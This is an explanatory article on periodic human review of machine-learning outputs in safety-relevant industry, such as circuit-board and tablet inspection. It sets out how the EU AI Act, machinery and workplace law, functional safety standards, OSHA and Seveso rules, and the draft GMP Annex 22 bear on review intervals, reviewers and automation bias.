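# Periodic human review of AI outputs in safety-relevant industry

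## What periodic human review is and where it fits in a plant

In a periodic human review of AI outputs, qualified people check at set intervals whether an artificial intelligence system's predictions were right. In industry, the system might predict whether a solder joint is sound, whether a pump will last until the next shutdown, or whether a batch can leave the site. These predictions usually come from machine-learning models, which learn patterns from past data instead of following rules written by an engineer. *Smart but Safe* (Gesmann-Nuissl and Meyer, 2025) lists camera-based quality control and predictive maintenance among the typical uses. In predictive maintenance, a model analyses a machine's vibration and temperature to anticipate a failure. In December 2025, the American and Australian cybersecurity agencies (CISA and ASD's ACSC) and their partners published *Principles for the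 Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology is the hardware and software that run physical processes. The guidance places machine-learning models at several levels of a plant, from the controller on a single machine to the systems that pool data from the whole site.

In many of these uses, a part moves down the line or a machine runs for another month because the system predicted "accept" or "safe". If the prediction was wrong, nothing visible happens at first, and the same may be true of the next thousand predictions. The plant therefore has to choose how people will find the mistakes. They can approve each prediction before anyone acts on it, check some predictions afterwards, study the system's record, or wait for a sign of trouble.

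In 2025, the US standards institute NIST held three workshops on monitoring AI after deployment. In *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) list among the open questions how often to monitor, whether to do it on a schedule or in response to events, and who should do the work. They write mainly about generative AI, which produces text or images, but consider the concepts relevant to other machine learning.

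### How an "accept" becomes a safety matter

Circuit-board inspection is a clear example of the routing problem. In *Towards Improved Research Methodologies for Industrial AI*, Pfab and Rothering (2025) describe a production line of the kind studied by Siemens, their employer. After soldering, an optical inspection machine photographs each board and measures whether the components are in the right place. Boards classed as good move to the next process step, while boards classed as defective go to a manual station, where an operator often finds nothing wrong with them. To save the operator's time, a manufacturer can add a machine-learning model that picks out the boards probably misclassified as defective and sends them onward without manual inspection. Pfab and Rothering call a defective board that gets through this way a "slip". They treat slips as far worse than unnecessary manual inspections,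 because an unnecessary inspection only puts the plant back where it was before it had the model.

People on such a line see only the items the model rejects, so an operator corrects a wrong "reject" within minutes but nobody sees a wrong "accept". Once the model is in use, people also stop producing the verdicts needed to check it. Pfab and Rothering point out that the whole business case for the model is that people produce fewer of those verdicts.

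None of this equipment is a safety device in the strict sense. Engineers reserve that term for equipment such as relief valves and emergency shutdown systems, which they design, certify and test to bring a process to a safe state. A vision system on a production line is a quality tool, but its output can still be safety-relevant, depending on the physical action it leads to. If a model misses a crack in a casting, the miss only produces scrap when a later pressure test would burst the casting, but it is a hazard when the casting goes straight into a brake assembly, whether or not the camera is certified. The same applies to a model that rates a bearing as healthy, leading the maintenance team to postpone the repair, and to one that predicts that a batch meets its specification, leading the plant to release it without a laboratory test.

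NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 22E-011*, a 2022 filing with the US road-safety regulator, describes a vision system that was meant to check for certain internal components on an assembly line for airbag inflators. The system failed to detect when components were missing, and inflators completed assembly without them. Only a review of the manufacturing data would reveal the fault before the airbag deployed. The system may well have used fixed rules, but a learned model that made the same error would have let the same inflators through.

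Plants can overlook this kind of error even when they list the risks. The agencies' guidance includes a fictional assessment of an AI system meant to predict generator failures 30 days ahead, and the only risk under that heading is that the plant might replace equipment too early. Failing to predict a failure is more dangerous, and nobody would know of the error until the generator stopped. Elsewhere, CISA and ASD's ACSC warn that operators who rely too much on AI can miss safety-critical information when the AI misses it, and say that humans remain responsible for functional safety.

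### Terms for errors and for checking

A silent failure is a fall in an AI system's accuracy that triggers no alarm and goes unnoticed until someone checks. The cause most often suspected is drift, a change over time in the input data, or in how the inputs relate to the correct answers, that can make a model less accurate. *Beyond Academic Benchmarks* (2025), a study of visual inspection, treats lighting, background and camera angle as sources of drift. According to *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* (2026), new yarn lots, dye batches and patterns change what counts as normal. The correct answer can also change while the images stay the same, for instance when a test engineer tightens the tolerance for a solder joint and the model keeps applying the old one.

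The detection rate is the share of wrong outputs, or of real defects, that a reviewer or a system catches, and it matters whether a quoted rate refers to outputs or defects. If a model rejects 95 of 100 cracked parts, its detection rate for defects is 95%. If a reviewer then checks the accepted parts and finds three of the five cracked ones, the reviewer's detection rate for the model's misses is 60%.

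A false alarm is the opposite error, a sound part that the system flags as defective. False alarms slow production and wear down operators' confidence in the system, so manufacturers try to filter them out. *Region-Aware Multi-View Inspection Using Deep Learning and Domain-Informed Decision Fusion* (2026) cautions that overly aggressive filtering may also suppress genuine defects, which then become slips.

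Prevalence is the share of reviewed items that contain an error or defect. It differs greatly between jobs that look alike. An operator at the reject station may find a bad board every few minutes, while a colleague who checks accepted boards could work for days without encountering one. Automation bias is the tendency to accept an automated recommendation without enough independent checking. A reviewer who sees a green "pass" next to the image before forming a view is at risk of this bias. Experiments give some idea of how large the effect is.

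In an output review, a qualified person compares the system's prediction with the evidence and decides whether the prediction was right. The reviewer can also be wrong. *A Real-Time On-Device Defect Detection Framework for Laser Power-Meter Sensors* (2025) reports that its AI system found faint but real defects in several sensor coatings that human inspectors had labelled good. When the reviewer and the model disagree, the plant therefore needs further evidence, such as a cut through the joint, an X-ray or a reading from another sensor.

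### Four ways to arrange the checking

The differences between the arrangements are easiest to see with a single fault. Suppose a vision model passes or rejects circuit boards, and at ten on a Tuesday morning its camera bracket slips by a few millimetres. The model starts passing boards with one kind of bad joint near the edge, but the number of rejects hardly changes.

**Approval of every output before use** means that a person looks at each board and the model's verdict before the board goes anywhere. This is a human-in-the-loop arrangement: the AI gives an input and the person makes the decision. It is the only one of the four that can stop the first bad board, and the only one with a fair chance of catching an error that never recurs. But it depends on the person's detection rate, which is hard to keep high on a fast line with very few defects. Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits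 of Safe AI Deployment*, object that some systems include a human merely to tick a box, with no real room for that human's judgment. Someone who judges one board at a time will also struggle to notice a slow change. If the model's misses rise from one a week to one a day, each approval will feel much like the last, and the trend will show only when somebody adds up the corrections. Approving every output is also expensive, and on the line that Pfab and Rothering describe, it would defeat the purpose of having the model.

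**Review of a sample at intervals.** Every Friday, for example, a reviewer picks some of the week's boards at random and inspects them afresh. The sample has to include boards that the model accepted, because those include the faulty ones it missed. Pfab and Rothering suggest random sampling as a simple way to get back some of the human verdicts that the model has removed, and they expect that research can find better ways to choose the sample. A sample can catch a persistent fault, because some of the many boards affected will probably be in it, but it will almost certainly miss an isolated error. A fault that starts on Tuesday is also not caught until Friday, after three days of boards have moved on. Whether that delay is tolerable depends on where the boards have gone. Those still in the warehouse can be sorted by serial number, which is a nuisance, but those in equipment that customers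 already use may require a recall. Manheim and Homewood argue that review after the fact is limited first by whether it can detect the failure at all, and then by how late the finding comes and whether anyone can still undo the consequences.

In a **periodic review of the performance record**, a group meets once a month or once a quarter to go through the accumulated figures, such as reject rates by product and shift, operators' corrections, results of the Friday samples and customer returns. Nobody re-inspects individual boards. CISA and ASD's ACSC recommend roughly this kind of session, in which vendors, operators and governance boards discuss agreed performance indicators. The record can show patterns that no single board shows, such as one product getting steadily worse since spring or the night shift correcting the model half as often as the day shift. Tuesday's fault reaches this meeting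 weeks late, if at all. The weakness of the record is that it contains only the errors somebody found. If nobody inspects accepted boards, a model that misses defects can have the same spotless record as a perfect one. Rao and colleagues report the same difficulty in AI monitoring generally, where the true answers are often delayed, costly or unavailable.

A **triggered review** starts after an event, such as a new solder paste, a model update, work on the camera, a complaint, or an alarm from automatic monitoring. If the bracket moved because a technician had cleaned the lens, and the plant requires a review after any camera work, somebody finds the fault within the hour. If it slipped by itself, the plant depends on its alarms. *Data Collection for Training Quality-Control AI in Carpet Manufacturing* recommends investigating a sudden change in the share of items that a model flags, but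 in this example the share barely changes. An alarm on low confidence, the model's estimate of how likely its answer is to be correct, may not help either. *A Dataset and Baseline for Deep Learning-Based Visual Quality Inspection in Remanufacturing* (2025) includes cases in which a model for inspecting used parts gave wrong answers with high confidence, and it suggests that one cause of error is wear or defect patterns that the model does not recognise. The only trigger left is a complaint, which may come after the harm has happened.

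Periodic review here means checking a sample of outputs and examining the record, both at regular intervals. Unlike approval, it does not hold up production. It is particularly useful for silent failures, which set off no alarm and so trigger no review. Where nobody approves each output, only a regularly scheduled check can limit how long such a failure lasts. The review interval, the longest time allowed between one periodic review and the next, is therefore a safety parameter. A plant can calculate it from the harm it is prepared to risk, assuming that a review finds any fault that is present.

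Most plants with something at stake will want a mixture. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026), a general framework for human oversight, allows for one. Its template has users specify whether monitoring at each layer of oversight is continuous, scheduled or conditional on other events. For the circuit boards, a sensible mixture might be approval for the few joints that carry a safety function, a weekly sample of the rest, a quarterly look at the record and a short list of events that trigger a review. The plant also has to decide beforehand what happens after a bad finding. CISA and ASD's ACSC advise operators to set thresholds at which a process falls back to non-AI systems. On the board line, that could mean sending every suspect board to the manual station again.

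### Who does what

Line operators work beside the system and see its outputs as they come. They can pull a part or stop the line, and they are often the first to notice that something looks odd, which makes them the best source of triggers. But they also have to keep pace with production, and a doubtful board slows them down. They may also see less than they used to. Where AI takes over inspection, as in the carpet mills, inspectors stop scanning every metre of cloth and judge only the cases the system flags, so they no longer see the defects it misses.

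An independent reviewer checks a sample of the model's outputs, preferably judging each case before seeing the model's verdict. Independent here means that the reviewer did not build the model, did not originally approve the parts, and is not responsible for the week's production figures.

The process expert, perhaps a soldering engineer or a metallurgist, knows what a defect is and how it affects a part in service. This person rules on borderline parts and decides what evidence can settle a dispute. A second reviewer can't replace the expert, because, as Manheim and Homewood note, further review can make up for a human slip but not for a lack of the understanding needed for a particular type of failure. For example, two reviewers who have never seen a certain kind of crack will both pass it.

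The model owner manages the AI system's versions, settings, logs and retraining. In many plants this will be someone at the supplier. The model owner needs the results of every review but should not grade the samples.

The plant manager sets the interval between reviews, frees up the reviewers' time and decides whether a suspect batch stays on site. These powers matter because, as Gaube and colleagues warn, poorly designed oversight can make people responsible for preventing harm without giving them the means to do it. A reviewer who finds a fault on Friday but cannot hold that day's shipment is in this position.

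An outside auditor, who may come from a customer, a certification body or a public authority, mostly examines the plant's reviews rather than its parts. The auditor checks whether the reviews took place, whether the reviewers could have found an error, and what the plant did when they found one. The line between monitoring and an audit is not sharp, and participants at the NIST workshops also asked how the two differ.

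These are roles, and one person can hold several. In a small foundry the process expert will probably also be the independent reviewer, which does little harm. It is worse when operators review their own approvals. Splitting one role between two people is also risky. When Gaube and colleagues tried their template on a hiring system, they found two formally designated overseers and saw that responsibility could get lost between them. The law gives some of these people additional duties, and it does not always divide the work the way a plant does.

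## What general law and safety standards require, and of whom

The broadest law on the subject is the European Union's AI Act of 2024, amended in July 2026, which applies across industries. It requires companies to arrange human oversight of some AI systems but does not specify how often a person must check the outputs. A plant that wants a fixed interval has to take it from the supplier's instructions, its own risk assessment, or an older safety law that sets one.

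The Act places duties on companies as providers and as deployers. A provider develops an AI system, or has one developed, and markets it or puts it into service under its own name. A deployer uses the system under its own authority. When a factory buys an inspection camera with a trained model inside, the supplier is normally the provider and the factory the deployer. A manufacturer that trains a model for its own line is both. Retraining can change these roles, because under Article 25 a company that substantially modifies a high-risk system becomes its provider. Since the July amendment, the European Union's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the original supplier must then tell the new provider about the system's known limitations and failure modes. This information would also be useful to people reviewing unmodified systems.

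### Which industrial systems count as high-risk

Nearly all the duties on oversight apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk. An industrial system can qualify under either of two annexes. Under Annex I, a system is high-risk if it is a product covered by EU product law, such as a lift or a pressure vessel, or a safety component of one, and that law requires an outside body to assess the product before sale. The system is still high-risk if the maker may skip the outside assessment by following official standards. Under Annex III, a system is high-risk if it is a safety component in the running of critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. McCann FitzGerald's *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight* calls this category a narrow gateway.

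A system is a safety component if its provider intends it to prevent or mitigate risks to the health and safety of persons or property, or if its failure endangers them. The Digital Omnibus added an exclusion for systems used solely for non-safety aspects of, for instance, optimisation, automation or quality control. Under the next paragraph of the law, however, any such system still qualifies if its failure would endanger health and safety.

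The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) apply both tests to industrial cases. The Commission published them in May, before the amendment, which left the tests essentially unchanged. One example of a safety component is an AI system that monitors gas concentrations in equipment for explosive atmospheres and commands a shutdown. It is high-risk if the equipment is of a type that needs outside assessment. An example for Annex III is an AI system that controls the fire alarms in a cloud computing centre.

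The European Commission does not treat an AI system on a farm robot as a safety component if it forecasts yields or optimises irrigation. A camera that grades carpet for faults of colour and pattern should likewise fall outside the category, since a missed fault would disappoint a customer but endanger no one. A system intended for optimisation can still be a safety component, however. The Commission gives the example of an AI system that tunes the combustion of a household gas appliance for efficiency, which is a safety component if the design allows a malfunction to produce carbon monoxide.

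Predictive maintenance may or may not count as safety-relevant, depending on its purpose and the consequences of its failure. The European Commission considers it a safety function to detect worn parts whose failure may hurt people. A model that its provider sells only to reduce downtime fails the purpose test but may still meet the consequences test. Relevant failures include false negatives and drift, as when a bearing model gradually stops detecting wear, but the danger must be more than theoretical.

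The AI Act's high-risk test is harder to apply to the inspection of parts on a production line. The circuit-board model described earlier is a component of an inspection machine, and a bad board endangers whoever later uses the equipment it goes into. A broad reading of the consequences test could cover that person. But the machine itself would also have to be a product that needs outside assessment, and many optical inspection machines probably are not. A learned system that did the same job as the inspection system that missed absent components in airbag inflators could therefore fall outside the high-risk class, even though the defects it misses can kill people. In that case, the Act's oversight duties would not apply, though vehicle law and the manufacturer's quality system still would.

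Under the Digital Omnibus, the duties for high-risk systems apply from 2 December 2027 under Annex III and from 2 August 2028 under Annex I. The EU postponed them mainly because the technical standards and national authorities were not ready. Many systems will be exempt for longer, because a supplier that lawfully sells at least one unit of a type and model before the relevant date can go on selling identical units without meeting the new requirements until it significantly changes the design. A plant that buys a gas monitor in 2030 may therefore receive one that was not designed to satisfy Article 14. Systems intended for use by public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case.

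### AI inside machinery

Much of the AI in a factory is built into machines. The Machinery Regulation of 2023 sets safety requirements for machines sold in the EU and applies from January 2027. The Digital Omnibus amended the AI Act by moving this regulation from Section A to Section B of Annex I. Section A lists product laws that apply alongside the full AI Act. For products under Section B, only a few articles of the Act apply directly, and they do not include those on oversight, deployers' duties or post-market monitoring.

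A camera system that detects a person in a robot cell and stops the robot, for example, remains a safety component, and Article 6 of the AI Act still determines whether it is high-risk. The requirements, however, will come from the Machinery Regulation. The Commission must add them through delegated acts, a form of secondary legislation, that apply by 2 August 2028. These acts must reflect the AI Act's design requirements for high-risk systems, including human oversight, and its articles on quality management, logs kept by providers, post-market monitoring and incident reports.

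That list omits Article 26, which contains the deployer's duties. The manufacturer of the robot cell will have to design it for oversight, but the AI Act may never require the factory that runs it to appoint competent overseers and monitor the system.

Employers' existing duties under the EU's 2009 directive on work equipment narrow the gap. If equipment is exposed to conditions that can make it deteriorate dangerously, employers must have competent people inspect it periodically, and also after exceptional events such as modifications, accidents or long periods out of use. This is close to the distinction between periodic and triggered review, and the directive likewise sets no fixed interval. But it was written with physical wear in mind. If a model gets worse because workers now wear jackets of a different colour, the equipment has not deteriorated in any ordinary sense, and an inspector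 who checks the lens and wiring will find nothing wrong.

The Machinery Regulation already has some of its own provisions on machine learning. It requires outside assessment of safety components with "self-evolving behaviour" that rely on machine learning to ensure a safety function, but it is unclear whether this covers a model that a supplier trains once and then freezes. For control systems of this kind, the regulation also requires data on safety-related decisions to remain available for a year, but it does not specify how often anyone must review the data.

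### What providers must make possible

Article 14 of the AI Act, on human oversight, mainly requires high-risk systems to be designed so that people can oversee them effectively while they are in use (European Commission, *Article 14*, consolidated text of 27 July 2026). The oversight measures must be proportionate to the risks, the system's autonomy and the context. The provider can build them into the system, identify measures for the deployer to carry out, or do both.

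The article then lists what the provider must enable the overseers to do, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They should be able to understand the system's capacities and limits, monitor its operation and notice anomalies. They should remain aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and be free to disregard or reverse it in any particular situation. They also need a stop button or something similar to halt the system in a safe state.

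On its face, the text allows a plant to have a person approve every output, review a weekly sample, or watch a screen with a stop button, provided the oversight is effective for the risk. But the power to reverse an output in a particular situation counts against relying on samples alone where the consequences are immediate, because nobody can reverse a wrong gas reading three days later.

Article 14 sets a minimum number of reviewers only for remote biometric identification, such as facial recognition, and no comparable rule covers industrial uses. At least two competent people must separately verify an identification before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for policing and border control.

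Once the system is on the market, Article 72 requires the provider to actively and systematically collect and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to evaluate whether it still complies with the requirements. Some of the data may come from deployers. The provider must follow a post-market monitoring plan, which is part of the technical documentation. The plan could naturally include a review interval, but the article does not require one. The Digital Omnibus dropped the idea of a compulsory template for the plan and instead requires the Commission to publish guidance with a voluntary template by 2 September 2027.

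The supplier's data will still lack the model's misses unless somebody in the factories inspects accepted parts and passes the results back.

### What deployers must do

Article 26 sets out the main duties of deployers, and the law firm Mishcon de Reya reproduces it with its recitals in *Article 26 Obligations of Deployers of High-Risk AI Systems*. The deployer must use the system according to its instructions and assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. Authority matters most in practice. A quality engineer who can diagnose a failing model but needs the production manager's consent to hold a shipment arguably lacks the authority to oversee the model.

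The deployer must also monitor the system's operation on the basis of the instructions. If the deployer has reason to believe the system may present a risk even when used as instructed, it must inform the provider or distributor and the authority without undue delay, and suspend use. After a serious incident, it must inform the provider immediately, then the importer or distributor and the authorities. As far as the deployer controls the input data, it must keep them relevant and sufficiently representative. A factory that controls its lighting and camera position, or decides which products go past the camera, in effect has a duty to watch for some causes of drift.

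The duty to suspend applies only once there is a reason for concern. A plant that never checks accepted parts will seldom have one, so a failure can go unnoticed for a long time while the plant appears to comply with this part of the article. The duty to monitor should prevent this, and what it requires depends largely on what the supplier wrote.

The overseer is a person rather than a company, and the Act gives that person no separate legal duties. The right-hand column of the table therefore lists what overseers must be able to do.

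| | Provider | Deployer | Assigned overseer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before use | Designs the system for oversight, writes the instructions, identifies measures for the deployer | Chooses competent overseers and gives them training, authority and support; informs affected workers | Understands what the system can and cannot do |
| In normal use | Collects and analyses performance data under a monitoring plan | Follows the instructions, monitors operation, looks after input data it controls | Notices anomalies, interprets outputs, stays aware of automation bias |
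| When something is wrong | Corrects the system and reports serious incidents to the authorities | Informs the provider and authorities; suspends use if there may be a risk | Disregards or reverses an output, or stops the system |
| Records | Keeps technical documentation, and logs under its control for at least six months | Keeps logs under its control for at least six months | No separate duty |
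| Interval between reviews | No fixed number | No fixed number | No fixed number |

### Where the number of days comes from

Under the Act, a provider generally has at most 15 days to report a serious incident, and less for the most serious kinds. Logs must be kept for at least six months. The Act sets no interval for reviewing outputs, so one has to come from a lower-level source.

A required review frequency is most likely to come from the instructions for use. Under Article 13 of the EU AI Act, the provider must describe the oversight measures there, along with any necessary maintenance and care measures, "including their frequency". A periodic test with reference parts is surely a care measure, but it is debatable whether a sample review of outputs is one. Article 26 obliges the deployer to follow the instructions and to monitor the system on the basis of them. If the provider of a high-risk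 gas monitor writes that a competent person must compare 50 of its readings with a calibrated instrument every month, the deployer is therefore legally required to do so. If the provider writes only "monitor regularly", the deployer must still monitor the system but has no set frequency or sample size to follow.

Suppliers have reasons to be vague about the review interval. A short interval makes the product more expensive to run, and a long one may look careless after an accident. Suppliers also know less than the plant's operator about how often its materials change. The recitals that Mishcon de Reya reproduces support this last point, stating that deployers know the context of use more precisely and can identify risks that nobody foresaw during development.

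The Act sets no interval for human review, so the next source for one is risk assessment. The provider must run a risk management process throughout the system's life, with regular systematic review, and the plant will usually have its own assessment for the equipment or the process. Either can establish how much harm a failure could do per day and how long the plant could tolerate it. The plant then writes the interval into its own procedure. Article 26 permits this because it leaves deployers free to organise their resources for oversight. An inspector can still ask the plant to justify the interval it chose.

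The retention period for logs must be appropriate to the system's purpose and at least six months. A plant that reviews its gas monitor once a year but deletes logs after six months will have lost half the year's record by the time of the review, so it should either keep the logs longer or review more often.

### Who answers for automation bias

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, object to how the Act divides responsibility for over-reliance. Article 14 requires providers to enable awareness of automation bias, but the bias arises from both the system's design and the context of use, and providers control only part of this. On a production line, for example, the supplier decides whether the screen shows the model's output before the operator has looked at the part. The factory decides how many parts the operator must judge per hour and what happens to someone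 who keeps stopping the line. Laux and Ruschemeier also question whether the Act should target awareness rather than the risk itself, and how anyone could enforce an awareness requirement.

Other parts of the Act partly address this. Article 14 lets the provider identify measures that the deployer must carry out, so a provider could specify that reviewers judge a sample before they see the model's outputs. Article 26 requires the deployer to follow the provider's instructions and to give overseers training, authority and support. As amended by the Digital Omnibus, the Act also requires providers and deployers to take measures to support their staff's AI literacy, but they need not guarantee that any individual reaches a particular level.

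The reply works only if the provider thinks of the right measures. Article 26 does not mention automation bias, and it does not clearly stop a factory from setting a pace that makes independent judgment impossible, unless "necessary support" is read to include enough time. That reading seems sensible, but authorities may not adopt it. The objection therefore still applies to the working conditions that matter most in a periodic review. A factory could easily show an inspector a training slide about automation bias, but the slide would prove little about whether the reviewers catch errors, which requires testing them.

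Laux and Ruschemeier propose that the technical standards supporting the Act should refer to the state of research on automation bias and hold both parties to account. The relevant draft is prEN 18229-1, a European standard on logging, transparency and human oversight. If the EU accepts the finished version as a harmonised standard and publishes a reference to it in the Official Journal, providers who follow it will be presumed to meet the corresponding requirements of the Act. The standard could then give "effective oversight" a more definite meaning, but the presumption concerns the design of systems, so a factory could not use it to show that its own reviews under Article 26 are adequate.

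The Digital Omnibus allows machinery manufacturers to rely on harmonised standards under the AI Act until equivalent ones exist under the Machinery Regulation.

### What the functional safety standards add

Engineers who design safety devices use a separate family of standards on functional safety, the part of safety that depends on a control or protection system working correctly. These standards were developed for hardware that fails at measurable rates and software that somebody specified line by line, and a learned model fits neither description well.

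ISO/IEC TR 5469:2024 is the main international attempt to connect AI and functional safety. It classifies uses of AI by how closely they relate to a safety function. AI may make automatic decisions as part of the safety function, serve in the safety system without making decisions, or be used only to develop the system. It may also be outside the safety function, with either some indirect influence on it or enough separation to have none. The document separately classifies the technology by whether existing functional safety standards are enough to develop and review it, whether other known methods can fill the gaps, or whether no adequate set of methods is available.

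For a plant deciding on reviews, the most useful question is whether the AI is separate from the safety system. Suppose an AI model recommends the set-point of a reactor, and a conventional trip shuts the reactor down at a fixed temperature regardless of what the model recommends. A wrong recommendation then wastes product, and a monthly review may be enough. If the plant also uses the model to decide when to test the trip, the model indirectly affects safety, and its errors deserve much closer attention even though its code is unchanged.

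However, TR 5469 is a technical report that describes methods and contains no requirements, so a plant cannot comply with it. It also gives no interval for human review. A technical specification, ISO/IEC TS 22440, is meant to go further, with parts on requirements, guidance and examples of application, but the committee was still drafting it in 2025. Until engineers have settled requirements, a buyer learns rather little from a supplier's statement that its AI follows functional safety principles, and should ask which function the model performs and what protects the plant when the model is wrong.

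### Laws that do fix intervals

Older laws on hazardous processes show that legislators can require human review at fixed intervals. The best-known American example is the process safety rule, 29 CFR 1910.119, which the workplace safety regulator OSHA issued in 1992. It applies to processes that involve highly hazardous chemicals above specified quantities, and it sets intervals for quite different things.

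| Interval | What it attaches to |
|---|---|
| At least every five years | A qualified team updates and revalidates the process hazard analysis, the study of what could go wrong and what protects against it |
| At least every three years | The employer audits its compliance with the rule; operators receive refresher training |
| Every year | The employer certifies that the operating procedures are current and accurate |
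| Within 48 hours | The employer starts to investigate an incident that caused, or could reasonably have caused, a catastrophic release |
| No fixed number | The employer inspects and tests process equipment, including sensors, alarms and interlocks |

The last row is the closest to an AI system that watches a process, and OSHA set no fixed interval there either. The employer must inspect as often as the manufacturer's recommendations and good engineering practice require, and more often if operating experience shows the need. The AI Act takes much the same approach, but Article 26 has no equally explicit rule that a deployer must shorten the interval because of its own experience. A deployer that finds three serious misses in one quarterly review would be foolish to wait another quarter, but it has to infer the duty to review sooner from its general duties.

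The fixed periods in the US rule apply to analyses, procedures and training, which exist at every covered site and age in roughly similar ways. Sensors and pumps vary more, and AI models vary even more than those. A model that reads the same gauge under constant light may stay accurate for years, while one that inspects castings from changing suppliers may fail within a week. If the law set a single interval for both, reviews would waste effort on the first model or come far too late for the second.

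The Seveso III Directive of 2012, the European law on major accident hazards, requires operators of the more hazardous sites to review their safety report at least every five years. They must also review it after a major accident, or when new facts or technical knowledge justify it. They must review and test their internal emergency plans at least every three years. The US rule requires employers to assess a change to process technology or equipment before they make it. An update to a model that controls or monitors the process would plausibly count as such a change.

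None of these periods should serve as a review interval for AI outputs. A team that revalidates a hazard analysis after five years might find that it assumes a 95% detection rate for a model nobody has tested since installation. That assumption could have been wrong for most of the five years. The hazard analysis is better suited to setting the review interval than to carrying out the review, because the team can record in it what happens if the model misses a fault, which other protection remains, and how many days of undetected failure the plant can accept. In the EU's rules for making medicines, the draft Annex 22 deals more directly with the outputs themselves.

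## Human review in the rules for making medicines

Companies that make medicines must follow good manufacturing practice (GMP), a set of rules covering everything from cleaning rooms to releasing batches. In July 2025, the EU opened a consultation on Annex 22, a new annex to its GMP guidelines on artificial intelligence. According to the European Commission's *Stakeholders’ Consultation on EudraLex Volume 4*, a working group of inspectors at the European Medicines Agency (EMA) drafted the annex with the Pharmaceutical Inspection Co-operation Scheme (PIC/S), an association of inspection authorities.

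The draft is of interest outside the pharmaceutical industry because, unlike the AI Act, it ties the amount of human review to how well the manufacturer has tested the model. A manufacturer can let a thoroughly tested model run under regular monitoring, but may need a person to review every output if it has tested the model less.

The consultation text of PIC/S's *Annex 22* covers machine-learning models in critical applications, meaning those that directly affect patient safety, product quality or data integrity.

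### Less testing, more review

Clauses 3.3 and 10.5 concern human-in-the-loop arrangements in which the manufacturer has put less effort into testing the model because a person makes the decision. Under clause 3.3, the description of the model's intended use should include the operator's responsibility, and the manufacturer should monitor the operator's training and consistent performance "like any other manual process". Under clause 10.5, the manufacturer should keep records of the process. The amount of review needed depends on how critical the process is and how much the manufacturer has tested the model, and it "may imply" checking or testing every output.

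If nobody knows how often the model is wrong, the quality of the decision depends on the person checking it, so that person's error rate matters as much as a machine's. Drapeau (2026), in *Europe Tried to Ban Generative AI From Critical GMP*, calls this an inverse relationship, because the less assurance a manufacturer has about the model, the more it needs about the human check.

The clauses don't define how little testing counts as diminished, and manufacturers and inspectors could disagree about what "may imply" requires. The International Society for Pharmaceutical Engineering (ISPE, 2025) nevertheless considered clause 10.5 too prescriptive and warned that it could discourage the use of machine learning. It pointed out that automatic monitoring can flag anomalies to an expert, so that people review outputs only when necessary. Such triggered review could reasonably replace approval of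 every output for a well-tested model, but clause 10.5 covers models that the manufacturer has tested less. The thresholds for such a model would be based on little evidence, and a silent failure would not cross them.

### A tablet inspection model with full testing

Suppose a factory wants to replace the inspectors who look for bad tablets with a camera and a trained model. The two defects that matter are chipped tablets and foreign tablets, which are tablets from another product that have got onto the line. A chip is mostly cosmetic, but a foreign tablet can give a patient the wrong medicine.

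Under clause 4.3, the acceptance criteria for a model should be at least as high as the performance of the process it replaces, so the factory first has to measure how well its inspectors detect defects. It mixes 100 chipped and 100 foreign tablets into ordinary production. The inspectors find 71 of the chipped tablets and 99 of the foreign ones, an overall detection rate of 85%.

Suppose the model finds 90 of each. At 90% overall, it appears to outperform the inspectors, but it misses ten foreign tablets where they missed one. To avoid being misled by the overall figure, the factory can set a separate criterion for each type of defect. PIC/S allows for such subgroups and makes a process expert responsible for the criteria, which the factory should approve before the test begins.

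Clause 4.3 may be the hardest part of the draft to satisfy. Drapeau writes that most organisations have never measured the error rate of the human process they are automating, although he gives no figures. ISPE objects that a direct comparison is sometimes impossible because the AI changes the process around it. The clause sets only a minimum. If tired inspectors find 71% of chipped tablets, a model that also finds 71% meets the requirement. The factory has to decide whether that is good enough.

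The factory needs to test the model on tablets it was not trained on, with labels that several experts or a laboratory have verified. It also needs enough of these tablets in each subgroup. If it has only 20 foreign tablets and the model finds all 20, the true detection rate could still be as low as 86%, at 95% confidence. The test should record which parts of each image led to the model's verdict, for example as a heat map, and someone should review these records before approving the results. If they show that the model rejects tablets because of glare on the tray, it has learned the wrong thing, even if it scores well.

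Under clause 9.2, the factory should set a confidence threshold and consider having the model mark very doubtful cases as "undecided" instead of classifying them. If one tablet in a thousand falls below the threshold, a batch of 500,000 will contain 500 undecided tablets, which an inspector can examine by hand. This is a good use of the inspector's time, but it doesn't catch tablets that the model wrongly accepts with high confidence.

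Once the model is running, no clause requires a person to look at every tablet. Three clauses on operation apply instead:

- **Change control (10.1).** The factory should document any change to the model, the system or the process and evaluate whether to test the model again. This includes changes to the physical objects that the model examines, so a shinier coating from a new supplier counts. If the factory decides not to retest, it should fully justify the decision.
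- **Performance monitoring (10.3).** The factory should regularly monitor the model's performance, as defined by its metrics, to detect changes such as a deteriorating lamp.
- **Input monitoring (10.4).** The factory should regularly check that the tablets and images still fall within the range for which it tested the model, and should define metrics for drift.

Change control is a form of triggered review, so it works only if someone knows about the change. The other two clauses are needed for changes that nobody reported. Input monitoring can show that tablets have become paler, but not whether the model now misjudges them.

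Performance monitoring appears to require more human work than the wording suggests. An obvious metric for the tablet model is the share of defective tablets it detects, which the draft calls sensitivity. As on the circuit-board line, somebody has to measure this by inspecting a sample of accepted tablets or sending known bad ones past the camera. In practice, clause 10.3 probably amounts to a periodic review, but it does not specify the reviewer or the sample, and "regularly" could mean every shift or every year.

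ISPE would merge clauses 10.3 and 10.4 and have manufacturers monitor performance "continually", checking the input only where appropriate. For sensitivity, manufacturers can meet this stricter-sounding requirement only if they keep receiving verified verdicts.

### The same model with reduced testing

Suppose instead that the factory has few defective tablets to test with and wants to start next month. It tests the model on a few hundred tablets from one line, then installs it as an aid to an inspector. The model marks suspect tablets on a screen, and the inspector decides which ones to remove.

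The description of the intended use should now state that the inspector is responsible for the decision, including for tablets that the model did not mark. The factory has to train the inspectors for this, check that they perform consistently and keep records. If a foreign tablet could reach a patient, an inspector from the medicines authority might well expect a person to review every output.

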